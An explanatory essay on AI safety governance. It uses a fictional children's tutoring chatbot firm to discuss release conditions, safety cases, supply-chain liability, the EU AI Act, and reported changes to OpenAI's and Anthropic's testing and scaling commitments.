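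A clear role makes objecting easier. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) reports a survey of 124 people who work on safety in fields such as aircraft, cars and industrial machinery. Of the 56 who said their role was clearly defined, 13 said this gave them clear responsibilities, authority and ways to raise a concern. Of the 30 without a clear role, 9 described unclear responsibilities or limited authority.

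One developer whom Gao and colleagues interviewed checks with the legal or compliance team before using sensitive customer data, and "if they say no, I just stop". Safety staff can rarely stop work just by saying no, so the plan has to specify who hears an objection next. The final step may be to go to a regulator. Marlow could report a false claim to a consumer-protection authority, but a regulator probably wouldn't act if the only complaint were a cancelled trial.

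### The client's request in week 6

Launching at the end of week 8, as the client wants, would cut the independent review and the family trial from Marlow's three-week final evaluation and leave only the retests.

Marlow's answer depends on the kind of rule it can cite. The wording of these four rules is invented:

| Rule | What the safety lead can say | What happens if the client insists |
|---|---|---|
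| General principle: "Take appropriate measures to protect children." | "We don't think retests alone are appropriate." | The client's lawyer disagrees, and the founder has to choose. |
| Detailed guideline: "Before launch, run a one-week trial with at least 30 families." | "This is the official advice. If a child came to harm, we'd have to explain why we ignored it." | Marlow can still launch in week 8, but the founder has to accept that risk in writing. |
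| Disclosure duty: "Publish the tests you ran before launch, and the results." | "Parents will be able to read that we skipped the review and the trial." | Marlow can launch in week 8 and report the missing tests. |
| Law requiring the test: "No one may sell a chatbot for children without a one-week trial with at least 30 families." | "We can't sell it at the end of week 8, and neither can Fernhill." | The trial stays, though the client may ask Marlow to drop something else. |

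The guideline is more useful than the general principle because an outside body chose the test, but the client will probably ask why Marlow needs 40 families when the official advice is 30.

Even the law protects only the steps it requires. It requires a one-week trial but doesn't mention an independent review, so Marlow could drop the review, run the trial in week 9 and legally launch a week early. If the review matters, Marlow has to protect it some other way.

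Marlow could fully comply with the disclosure duty after cutting most of the evaluation. It might publish this:

> After the final repairs, we repeated all our test conversations and found no harmful answers. Nobody outside the development team reviewed the tutor before launch, and no families tried it.

If the results are accurate, this statement is honest and meets the duty. Marlow would break the rule only by hiding the missing tests or claiming to have done them. The duty still puts some pressure on Marlow, because a parent or school might read the statement and choose another tutor. But if nobody reads it, the client loses almost nothing by launching early.

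Under the European Commission's chapter, a developer may send its full safety report to the EU's AI Office up to 15 business days after launch. That is three weeks, the same length as Marlow's whole evaluation. To get this extra time, the developer must promptly send an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and the AI Office must believe that the developer is acting in good faith. The extra time applies only to the report, since the chapter separately asks for the full assessment before launch. A law that required only the report would not ensure that the assessment was finished by then.

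After a shortened test, the interim report is harder to write than a list of tests. Marlow can easily list the tests and state that no families tried the tutor, but it would struggle to explain why the tutor is safe for children at home without ever having watched a child use it there.

### Specific rules or safety cases

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases became more common after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s raised doubts about relying on detailed design rules. In some industries, including nuclear power and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before an operator gets a licence.

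Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe four parts, which Marlow could fill in like this:

- **Objective:** children aged eight to eleven can use the tutor at home without a serious risk of harm.
- **Argument:** the filters stop harmful answers, and a trained person quickly learns of any child in danger.
- **Evidence:** the test conversations, the independent review and the family trial.
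- **Scope:** this version of the model, in English, for reading practice only.

If the client wants to drop the trial, someone has to explain what other evidence shows that the tutor is safe in a family's home. If there isn't any, the argument is incomplete, and a reviewer should not approve the launch.

A specific rule is still easier to defend under deadline pressure than a safety case. If the law requires a one-week trial, that takes one sentence to explain, and the client can look it up. With a safety case, the client can argue that the test conversations are enough evidence, and a reviewer under pressure may agree. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers have to use judgement and will sometimes pass an inadequate case.

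Safety cases adapt to product changes better than specific rules do. If Marlow lets children speak to the tutor instead of typing, a rule written for typed conversations may not require any new tests, but Marlow's safety case would have to cover speech, including what happens when the tutor mishears a child. Specific rules can also lock in a poor test when experts don't yet know which tests work, and they give developers little reason to do more than the minimum.

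The two approaches also place the burden of proof differently. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise, as NASA once required for launches. Under a specific rule, the regulator has to work out which test is needed, and the developer only has to show that the system passed it. A developer could therefore meet the rule while suspecting a danger that the test doesn't cover.

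Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for frontier AI because the technology changes quickly, developers know more about it than regulators, and only a few well-funded companies would have to write them. Few of these reasons apply to Marlow. A regulator could not review a long safety case from every small firm that makes a reading app, and most of those firms could not afford to write one. A short list of required tests would suit these firms better.

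A frontier developer may need both specific rules and safety cases. Buhl and colleagues suggest rules for risks that experts understand well and safety cases for the rest. As the technology advances, regulators could turn methods that have worked into rules for later systems of similar ability. Inside a company, one team would write the safety case, another would review it, and senior managers would make the decision. Staff should start writing the case early in development, because if they leave it to the final week, they are likely to defend whatever the company has already built.

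There is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics warn that safety cases can create false confidence and that their writers tend to look for evidence that supports a launch. Buhl and colleagues suggest that an outside group could write the opposing case, explaining why the system may be unsafe.

### How release conditions fail

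**Tests come last.** Gleirscher and Nyokabi asked safety practitioners how badly seven problems affected their work. The table shows the share who reported a medium or high negative impact:

| Problem | Medium or high impact |
|---|---|
| Late or unclear choice of safety concepts | 88% |
| Postponed safety decisions | 86% |
| Inexperienced safety engineers | 85% |
| Mistakes in hazard analysis | 84% |
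| Schedule pressure | 78% |
| Budget cuts | 78% |
| Vague safety standards | 71% |

More respondents reported harm from late decisions than from schedule pressure itself. One wrote, "Our job always gets delayed and we are the last to get the inputs". Another said that safety becomes more expensive when staff can't start early, and that colleagues then see the safety practitioner as "a late check in the box".

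The respondents were volunteers, mostly recruited online, and some complained that the questions were leading. They also saw commercial pressure as less of a problem than many AI developers do. Only 36% said that economic factors often had a strong influence on how their organisations handled hazards, while 48% said they did so rarely or occasionally. Many worked in industries with long-established safety rules, so AI firms may be under more pressure to compromise on safety.

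**Waivers become routine.** Suppose Marlow's founder waives the family trial for the September launch and again for a January update. By the summer, nobody includes the trial in the plan. The form still lists it as a condition, but this is only symbolic compliance.

Marlow can make this less likely by sending the board any repeat waiver of a condition, with a count of earlier ones. The board might find the trial too slow for small updates and approve a shorter version for them. That would be better than keeping a condition everyone expects the founder to waive. The reason for the condition also matters. Deng and colleagues found that arguments from profit tended to produce only surface-level compliance.

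**The requirement is too abstract to schedule.** In a survey Gleirscher and Nyokabi ran in 2017, 79 respondents gave an opinion on the standards and methods for making AI and machine-learning systems safe. Seventy-one called them inadequate or only slightly adequate, and none called them very adequate. This was the worst result among seven kinds of technology. For medical systems, half of those with an opinion rated the standards and methods adequate or better.

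ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act have appeared since then, but a developer still has to turn many of their requirements into specific tests. A developer can check whether a requirement is specific enough by asking what day the test will start and what result would stop the launch. If nobody at Marlow can answer, the requirement is not ready to go into the release plan.

Marlow may have to interpret the rule itself. If it decides that "appropriate measures" means a trial with 40 families, it should write that down in week 1, give its reasons and ask a lawyer or the regulator whether they agree. The client may still object in week 6, but will find it harder to argue that Marlow invented the trial to avoid an earlier deadline.

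## Dividing responsibility among platforms, model suppliers, clients and investors

Marlow's release conditions bind only Marlow. Suppose the model supplier moves its customers to a newer version in week 8, the day after Marlow finishes its retests. The tutor now runs on a model that nobody has tested with children, and Marlow may not notice until the answers change. The supplier's terms of use let it update the model whenever it likes, so it has broken no promise. It also doesn't know that the tutor's users are eight to eleven years old.

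If the new version gives a child a harmful answer, each party would have a reasonable case for not being responsible. The supplier can blame Marlow for not retesting, Marlow can blame the update, and the tutoring chain can say it bought a finished product.

### The accountability horizon

A product like Marlow's tutor passes data between systems that different firms control. A child's message might go from the app to a cloud host, then to Marlow's filters, then to the supplier's model and back. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that each firm usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step further on, but none beyond that. They call this limit the firm's "accountability horizon".

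A firm may see little of the work done even by the firms it deals with directly. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a firm gives a model before the user's message. Several firms can each add one, and each sees only its own. Marlow might instruct the model to stop the lesson when a child mentions self-harm, without knowing that the supplier has instructed it to keep conversations going.

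This is a problem for laws based on risk assessment, including the EU AI Act. Assessing a risk requires knowing how the supplier made the model and how people will use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no firm knows or controls enough of both, and that risk-based rules are therefore "arguably not appropriate" for such products. That seems too strong in Marlow's case. Marlow can test the finished tutor without knowing how the supplier trained the model, and its tests would catch many harmful answers, though they can't show how the next version will behave.

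*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the firm using an AI system may never hear about a risk:

- Another firm knows about the risk but keeps it confidential.
- The firm that created the risk doesn't know about it.
- The risk appears only when several firms' technologies work together.

A contract that requires suppliers to disclose known risks helps only with the confidentiality problem. The other two problems require a firm to test the assembled product, and the contract should name that firm.

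Marlow has little leverage to demand such a contract, because it has no product without its supplier and the supplier would lose very little if Marlow left. Cobbe and colleagues describe how large suppliers use this imbalance to offer "take-it-or-leave-it" contracts, in which they deny liability and keep the right to change or withdraw the service. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that every boundary between organisations gives them a chance to pass on the blame.

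Outsiders also have trouble seeing these arrangements. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from 36 large model developers and uses more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blog posts to map links among about 9,700 organisations. A regulator can use the map to see that two firms work together, but it omits private deals, and the terms on who pays for an accident are usually in private contracts.

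Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it moves between firms, and making suppliers check who their customers are, as banks do. They concede that customer checks and monitoring would extend a supplier's view by only a step or two. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each firm contributed to a risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. For Marlow's tutor, the starting point looks like this:

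| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | How it trained and tested the model, but little about the children | The model, its built-in filters and Marlow's access | EU duties for general-purpose models, and whatever its contract doesn't exclude |
| Marlow | The conversations and its own test results | Its prompts, filters and alerts, and its choice of supplier | Its claims about the tutor, its handling of children's data and its contract with the chain |
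| Tutoring chain | The children, the tutors and parents' complaints | The budget, the launch date and how tutors use the product | Its promises to parents, and more if it sells the tutor under its own name |
| App store | The store listing, the installed app and user reviews | Whether the app stays on sale | Usually little of what one app says to a child |
| Investor | The accounts and whatever the founder reports | Funding and board votes | Usually only the money it invested |

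### Platforms

Voice assistants closely parallel AI apps because outside developers build products that run on their own servers and reach users through a large company's store. For *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant*, Abdi, Seymour and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 of these developers, half of them professionals and half hobbyists, for about half an hour each. The researchers used three interviews to refine their questions and analysed the other 27.

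All the developers knew they were responsible for their app's privacy policy, but hobbyists often saw it as something the platform wanted rather than a duty under laws such as the GDPR. One said, "I found some really good privacy policies online and copied them." None described worrying about the consequences of an inadequate policy. Many also assumed that Amazon handled security because their app ran on its servers.

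A developer who mistakes a law for an app store rule will probably do just enough to satisfy the store's reviewer. The mistake also weakens the developer's position with a client. If Marlow says that the app store requires a parental consent screen, the chain may suggest offering the tutor through a website instead, where the store's rules wouldn't apply but the US children's privacy law still would. Marlow should therefore record the source of each requirement beside the release condition it supports.

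Amazon and Google both certified apps before listing them, and developers found the process unpredictable. One complained that Amazon had rejected a feature after approving it about 20 times. Another launched an app in several countries at once, and the French and Mexican reviewers each objected to something no other country's reviewers had noticed. Most of the professionals who built for Alexa could speed up the process through contacts inside Amazon.

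Developers also learned to avoid certification. They had to resubmit an app if they changed the phrases it recognised, but not if they changed the code on their own server that produced the answers. One professional said that if you could get away with a server-side change, "you always would". Marlow could likewise replace its model or loosen a filter without the store reviewing the app again. Abdi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers submitted 615 voice apps that broke the platforms' policies. All the Alexa apps passed, as did 39% of the Google Assistant apps.

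Abdi and colleagues argue that this system protects the platforms. The law holds developers responsible for the data they collect. A platform that gave detailed advice might share the blame if a developer followed it and still broke the law, so platforms give little. Certification also lets them say they already check apps and don't need tighter regulation. This argument fits what the developers described, but the researchers didn't interview anyone at Amazon or Google, and part of the argument rests on developers' suspicion that popular apps get stricter checks.

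Pushing liability onto developers gave some of them a reason to resist clients. One developer collected as little personal data as possible because "it just opens me up to too much risk". The developer said that companies wanted to know everything about their users and that "we push back quite strongly on that".

**App-store requirements as a private rule.** Marlow and Fernhill both need the app store to reach families' phones. If the store requires a view for parents, the chain can't avoid that requirement by hiring Fernhill. This is why one of the virtual-reality developers wanted stores to reject apps without basic protections. A phone-app developer described the same effect in *Security Thinking in Online Freelance Software Development* (Rauf, Petre and colleagues, 2023), saying that because of the stores' strict rules, "we are never going to compromise security – and even we can't".

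However, the rule binds only firms that use the store, and the store's owner may have commercial interests of its own. One voice-app developer said Amazon had delayed an app, added a policy that banned one of the app's features, and then rejected the app. About six weeks later, according to the developer, an Amazon-owned company launched a product with the same feature.

Store rules also work better for visible safeguards than for tests, because reviewers can check the safeguards more easily. A reviewer can see whether the tutor has a consent screen and a view for parents. If the store required a family trial, the reviewer could ask for Marlow's two-page report but would struggle to find out whether 40 families took part.

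Abdi and colleagues want regulators to make platforms recheck apps regularly and give developers time to fix problems. They also suggest that platforms host the apps' code, so developers can't change it without the platform's knowledge. Hosting the code would help less with AI products, because their behaviour also depends on a model that may be running on a third company's servers.

### Clients and contractors

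A client can decide what a developer gets paid to do, and freelance software work shows how this affects security. Rauf and colleagues interviewed 20 freelancers, most of them in South Asia, for 30 to 45 minutes each. The researchers told them the interviews were about software development in general, to see who would mention security unprompted. Nine freelancers did, and said they raised it when negotiating with clients. When asked about security, six more said it was a concern and five said it was not.

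Many of the freelancers said that they compromised on security because they lacked time or money, and several said that clients wouldn't pay for it. One said that when they warned non-technical clients about weaknesses in their software, the clients suspected them of trying to earn more money. Trust helped another freelancer, whose client would offer $50 or $60 for work quoted at $200 but accepted the quotes in full after several projects. The extra cost of security may be modest, since one participant estimated that secure development adds 10% to 20% to the price.

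Some freelancers said they paid attention to security because someone other than the client required it, citing app-store rules, a US health-privacy law and independent auditors on government projects. These accounts are self-reported, and the researchers recruited the freelancers through social networks and personal contacts.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested what freelancers do. They posed as a start-up and hired 43 of them to finish the sign-up page of a photo-sharing site. About half received instructions to store users' passwords securely, and the others received the same task with no mention of security. The offered pay was either €100 or €200. The results leave out one freelancer who suspected a study:

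| Condition | Freelancers whose first version stored passwords securely |
|---|---|
| The client asked for security | 13 of 21 |
| The client didn't mention it | 4 of 21 |
| €200 | 11 of 22 |
| €100 | 6 of 20 |

Which instructions the freelancers received made a statistically significant difference. Their rate of pay did not, though with so few people the experiment could have missed a real effect. Much of the problem was that nobody had asked for secure storage. When the researchers requested it after seeing an insecure first version, half the freelancers delivered a new version within about three hours. One asked for another €20.

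Explicitly asking for security wasn't enough by itself. Eight of the 21 freelancers who were asked still submitted insecure work, and five of the 13 whose work counted as secure had used an outdated method that scored one point out of seven. Clients who can't judge the work themselves need someone else to check it. Pay also affected whether freelancers took the job. When the offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 accepted it at €100 and 14 of 20 at €200.

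Marlow is the tutoring chain's contractor, so the same lessons apply. "The tutor must be safe for children" is an even vaguer requirement than "store passwords securely", so the contract should name the tests, the pass marks and a person who understands the results.

The marketplaces where clients find freelancers also have some influence on security. In *Security in Online Freelance Software Development*, Rauf, Lopez and colleagues (2023) point out that ratings mostly reward meeting the deadline and communicating well. Clients can more easily find freelancers who have good ratings and many finished projects, so a newcomer may accept insecure projects to build a profile and become choosier later. They argue that developers, clients and marketplaces should share responsibility for security, but they don't test whether different ratings would change anyone's behaviour.

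### Model suppliers and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties by legal role, and the main roles are provider and deployer. *Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system in its work.

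A firm can take on a provider's duties without writing any code. activeMind.legal's *Article 25* reproduces the rule, which covers a firm that puts its name on a high-risk system already on sale or substantially modifies one. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, adds that turning someone else's system to a high-risk use has the same effect. These examples assume that the firms operate in the EU:

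| Situation | Who is the provider? |
|---|---|
| Marlow builds the tutor on a rented model and sells it under its own name | Marlow for the tutor; the supplier for the underlying model |
| The chain commissions a tutor and offers it under the chain's name | The chain |
| The chain puts its logo on a high-risk tutor that Marlow already sells | The chain, though their contract may divide the duties differently |
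| The chain uses Marlow's tutor as sold | Marlow; the chain is a deployer |
| The chain takes a chatbot that answers parents' questions and uses it to rank job applicants | The chain, because recruitment is a high-risk use |

The provider of a high-risk system has to test it, document it and report serious incidents to the authorities. The deployer has to follow the instructions, have a person oversee the system, and tell the provider about serious incidents. These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

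Cobbe and colleagues criticised an early draft of the Act for giving duties to firms that could not carry them out. A customer who used an AI service for a purpose its supplier hadn't intended would become responsible for how the supplier had trained and tested it, while the supplier, which could meet those duties, would have none. The researchers warned that customers would pretend to comply.

The final Act partly fixes this. According to Bluenote Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, the original provider must cooperate closely with the new one and make the necessary information available. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often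 far more complex than the roles in the Act.

The duty to cooperate has a large exception. Under the Act as passed in 2024, it doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a firm's standard terms can return its customers to the position that Cobbe and colleagues described. Marlow should read these terms in week 1, while it can still choose another supplier.

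The supplier's separate duty to inform the firms that build on its model may start later for an older model. According to the European Commission, suppliers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If Marlow chooses an older model because it is cheap and familiar, the supplier may not have to give Marlow this information before launch.

Marlow could also avoid surprise updates by using an open model, which it can download and run itself. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* notes that developers who do this keep control of their safety tools and face less risk from unexpected changes. But Marlow would have to find, test and maintain its own filters, whereas most closed models come with some built in.

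Data-protection law divides responsibility in a similar way. Cobbe and colleagues explain that a customer such as Marlow would probably count as the "controller" of the personal data, which makes it mainly responsible for complying with EU law. The supplier would claim to be a "processor" that only follows Marlow's instructions, even though it largely decides how the model works. The EU's highest court looks at who actually makes the decisions, whatever the contract says, but Marlow would benefit from this only if a regulator investigated or a court heard a case.

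### Investors and insurers

Investors can influence safety work without knowing much about it. Winecoff and Watkins interviewed start-up entrepreneurs for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*. Two of them had presented the scientific strengths of their products to investors, who dismissed the work as "science projects" or "high school projects".

Some investors and clients also rewarded figures that looked good but meant little. One entrepreneur said that people wanted to see accuracy above 90%. If the right answer was among a model's first three guesses less than 90% of the time, the company could count the first five guesses instead. The entrepreneur said that people see the 9 and "don't even think about what it's measuring". Another entrepreneur had used more varied, realistic data so that the product would work for more people, but its scores then looked worse than those of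 competitors who had used easier data.

Some of the founders turned down investors whose goals or values differed from theirs, and several raised money from the public through crowdfunding, which gave investors little control. Turning investors down was easier for a company with plenty of offers, and one entrepreneur said of investors in AI that "they find you".

Official approval could make careful testing matter more to customers. One entrepreneur who worked on medical AI found customers "much more receptive to the FDA stamp than they are to stats", referring to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But other entrepreneurs found the process so expensive and unclear that they looked for loopholes, and one company moved away from products that it thought could save lives. The study includes only entrepreneurs' accounts and predates the recent surge of investment in AI.

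The law rarely holds an investor responsible for a product. A shareholder in a limited company can normally lose only the money it invested. If Marlow's tutoring product harms a child, the family could sue Marlow but probably not the fund that owns a third of it. There are exceptions, such as when an owner uses a company as a front for fraud. Anyone the investor appoints to Marlow's board takes on a director's duties, but owes them mostly to the company, not to the children who use its product. If the investor presses for an early launch and the founder agrees, the law will usually treat the launch as Marlow's decision.

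Securities law mainly protects investors. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose important risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Safety staff at a listed company can cite these rules to challenge a false claim about testing. But a company that admits its testing is weak may have done all that securities law requires. Anthropic's warnings to investors about catastrophic AI risks, for example, don't oblige it to run any particular test.

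Insurers have a more direct interest in safety because they pay for accidents. They could ask for test results before covering a product, charge more to cover an untested one, or refuse to pay if the developer skipped a test it had promised to run. Caskey and Ozel's results from states with costlier injury insurance suggest that insurance costs can make managers more careful.

Insurers have few past AI accidents to base prices on, and they may exclude a risk they can't price. There is little public evidence about the safety conditions that AI insurers set, or about whether investors check a start-up's tests before investing. Marlow can at least ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers harm from the tutor's answers.

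### A worked allocation: a customer-service agent

Suppose the tutoring chain also asks Marlow for an AI agent that can answer parents' questions about fees, move their bookings and give refunds of up to $200. Marlow builds it on the rented model, and the chain puts it on its website under the chain's own name.

If the chain operates in the EU, it is probably the agent's provider, since it had the system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The agent isn't high-risk if it handles only fees and bookings, but it must make clear to parents that they are talking to a machine. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) cover the scope of this duty. The chain can't build the notice itself, so its contract with Marlow must assign that work.

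The contract might divide the main tasks like this:

| Task | Who does it | Who pays | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model for general risks | Supplier | Supplier | The supplier's standard terms promise nothing about Marlow's use |
| Test the finished agent | Marlow | Chain, as a separate item in the price | The agent goes live only after the chain's child-protection officer approves the results of 300 test conversations |
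| Retest after a model update | Marlow | Chain, for up to four updates a year | Marlow may switch the agent off until it passes, with no penalty |
| Tell parents it is a machine | Marlow builds the notice, and the chain keeps it on the page | Chain | Neither may remove it |
| Check live conversations | The chain reads everything the agent marks as a complaint; Marlow reads 50 random conversations a week | Each pays its own staff | The chain gives Marlow access to the records |
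| Report incidents | Whoever finds one tells the other within 24 hours. The chain contacts the family and any authority, and Marlow tells the supplier | Each pays its own staff | Neither may delay a report to protect a launch or a sale |
| Compensate a family | The chain pays first | Marlow repays up to $300,000 if its work was at fault | The chain gives up this repayment for harm that a test would have caught, if it asked Marlow to drop that test |

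The last clause is useful when the client wants an earlier launch. If the chain asks Marlow to skip the 300 conversations, Marlow can reply that the chain will bear the cost of any problems the conversations would have revealed. The chain's managers then have to consider that cost during the call, which they might otherwise not do until after an accident.

Suppose the supplier updates the model on a Friday evening without notice. On Saturday a mother writes that a tutor has hit her son. The old version would have passed her message to a person. The new one sends an apology, books a different tutor and marks the conversation as a change of booking. The chain's staff don't read it because it isn't marked as a complaint, and it isn't among Marlow's 50 random conversations. The chain finds out on Wednesday, when the mother phones, and by then the tutor has taught three more days of lessons.

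The chain tells Marlow the same day, Marlow switches the agent off, and the child-protection officer takes over the case. The reporting clauses work. But suppose the chain later pays the family $400,000, and Marlow accepts that it should have noticed the update. The supplier's terms limit its liability to the past year's fees, which were $12,000. The cost falls like this:

| Party | Share of the $400,000 |
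|---|---|
| Marlow | $288,000 |
| Tutoring chain | $100,000 |
| Model supplier | $12,000 |
| Marlow's investor | Nothing directly, though its shares may lose value |

The supplier's update caused the failure, but the supplier pays 3% of the cost. Marlow, with a turnover of $1 million, might not survive paying its share. Its insurer may cover some of that share, unless the policy excludes harm from AI.

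Marlow probably can't persuade the supplier to accept more liability, but it can reduce the danger in other ways. It could choose a supplier that lets customers stay on a fixed version of the model, or run a short automatic test every hour and switch the agent off if the answers change. It could also add a simple filter that sends any message about a child being hurt to a person before the model sees it. The filter would protect children better than any of the clauses, because it would still work after a model update.

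The agent isn't a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, and the incident rules in California and New York cover only frontier developers, so these laws still wouldn't require anyone to report the failure to a regulator. Marlow tells the supplier, but the supplier's terms don't oblige it to warn its other customers, so another firm using the same update may also learn of the failure from a parent's phone call.

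## Holding a safety decision when a client or a competitor pushes

Even if the contract is good, the tutoring chain may call Marlow again to ask for an earlier launch. Someone at Marlow then has to refuse, perhaps again the following week. Small firms rarely leave a public record of such calls. Journalists, courts and watchdogs have followed OpenAI and Anthropic much more closely, and between 2024 and 2026 both companies had rivals or clients that made a safety measure expensive to keep.

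### OpenAI's shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski reported in the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) that the team testing the model for severe risks had about a week, and that the company had sent out invitations to a launch party before it knew the results. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models before release. The promise didn't specify how long the tests should last, so OpenAI could say it had kept it. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

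Criddle (2025), in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days to assess a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months. Criddle's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is a reasonable defence of shortening tests that ask every new model the same questions, but automation is less likely to replace the slow exploration that uncovered GPT-4's abilities.

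Both articles relied heavily on unnamed people, and neither could show what longer tests would have found.

In the same month as Criddle's report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce any such change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A manager who wanted to relax the requirements could now cite a rival's launch as a reason allowed under the framework.

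### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first safety framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy linked safeguards to what a model could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger filters and better protection against theft of the model. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and release.

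On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest level of security against model theft as "currently not possible".

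*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, identifies competition as the company's main justification. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the same situation as the two-firm game, in which the firm that tests alone earns least. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

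The main changes were:

| Subject | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready in time | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
| Security against theft by foreign governments | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model that can do a junior researcher's job | Write a case explaining how Anthropic has made the risk acceptable | No such duty; a strong argument is recommended to the industry at a higher threshold |
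| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Future safety plans | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public "roadmap" of specific goals, which Anthropic grades but doesn't have to meet |
| Reports on risk | Reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

Anthropic also promised to try to match a rival's safeguard if it had strong evidence that the safeguard worked better and cost about the same.

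Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's update at first and came to see it more favourably, but they still think it makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have warned the public, whereas few people will react to a report that admits the risk is too high and then justifies the release. Rivals may also use the update as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it has to bring in an outside reviewer only when a model is extremely capable and the company has redacted a significant part of the report.

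The old promise was also less firm than many people believed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". A footnote in a later version let it do so if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding. They conclude that it is better for the company to be honest about the constraints than to retain a promise it wouldn't keep.

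That is a good argument for an outsider trying to predict what Anthropic will do, but it is less comforting for the company's safety staff. In January they could tell a manager that the policy required a pause, and the manager would have had to invoke the footnote. By March they could say only that the next risk report would have to describe the gap. The company had replaced its promise to act with one to disclose, which is easier to keep while launching on time.

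### Whether legal force makes promises weaker

Anthropic changed its policy less than eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. The law allows the state to fine a large frontier developer for breaking its published framework, so the timing raises the question of whether making these frameworks enforceable encourages companies to promise less.

Anthropic did not give legal liability as a reason. It has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI has done the same with its Frontier Governance Framework. A company with two documents can put its ambitions in one and what it is sure it will do in the other, and the law will mainly enforce the second. Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

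OpenAI's experience is evidence against a simple decline. On the points in the Midas Project's second complaint, the document OpenAI wrote to comply with the law required more than its older, voluntary framework did.

Fining companies for broken promises without setting a minimum for what they must promise still gives them an incentive to write vaguely. Suppose a law required makers of children's chatbots to publish a testing plan and follow it. One maker, Marlow, promises a trial with 40 families, manages only 30, and breaks the law. Another, Fernhill, promises "appropriate testing", runs no trial, and can argue that it has complied. If the law also required a trial with at least 30 families, Fernhill would be in breach, and Marlow could promise 30 and treat the other ten as optional.

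A researcher could test this by comparing how specific the frameworks were before and after January 2026, and by checking whether those of companies above California's $500 million revenue threshold changed more than the rest. Only about a dozen companies publish frameworks, so the result would be suggestive at best.

### A client that wanted the limits removed

Competitors influenced the decisions described so far. In early 2026 Anthropic also came under direct pressure from a client, the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's contracts banned the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)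 takes these dates from a later court opinion:

- **24 February:** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept the new term.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk.
- **6 March:** The department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

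The meeting took place the day Anthropic published its new scaling policy, but the disputed limits were in Anthropic's contracts and didn't depend on that policy.

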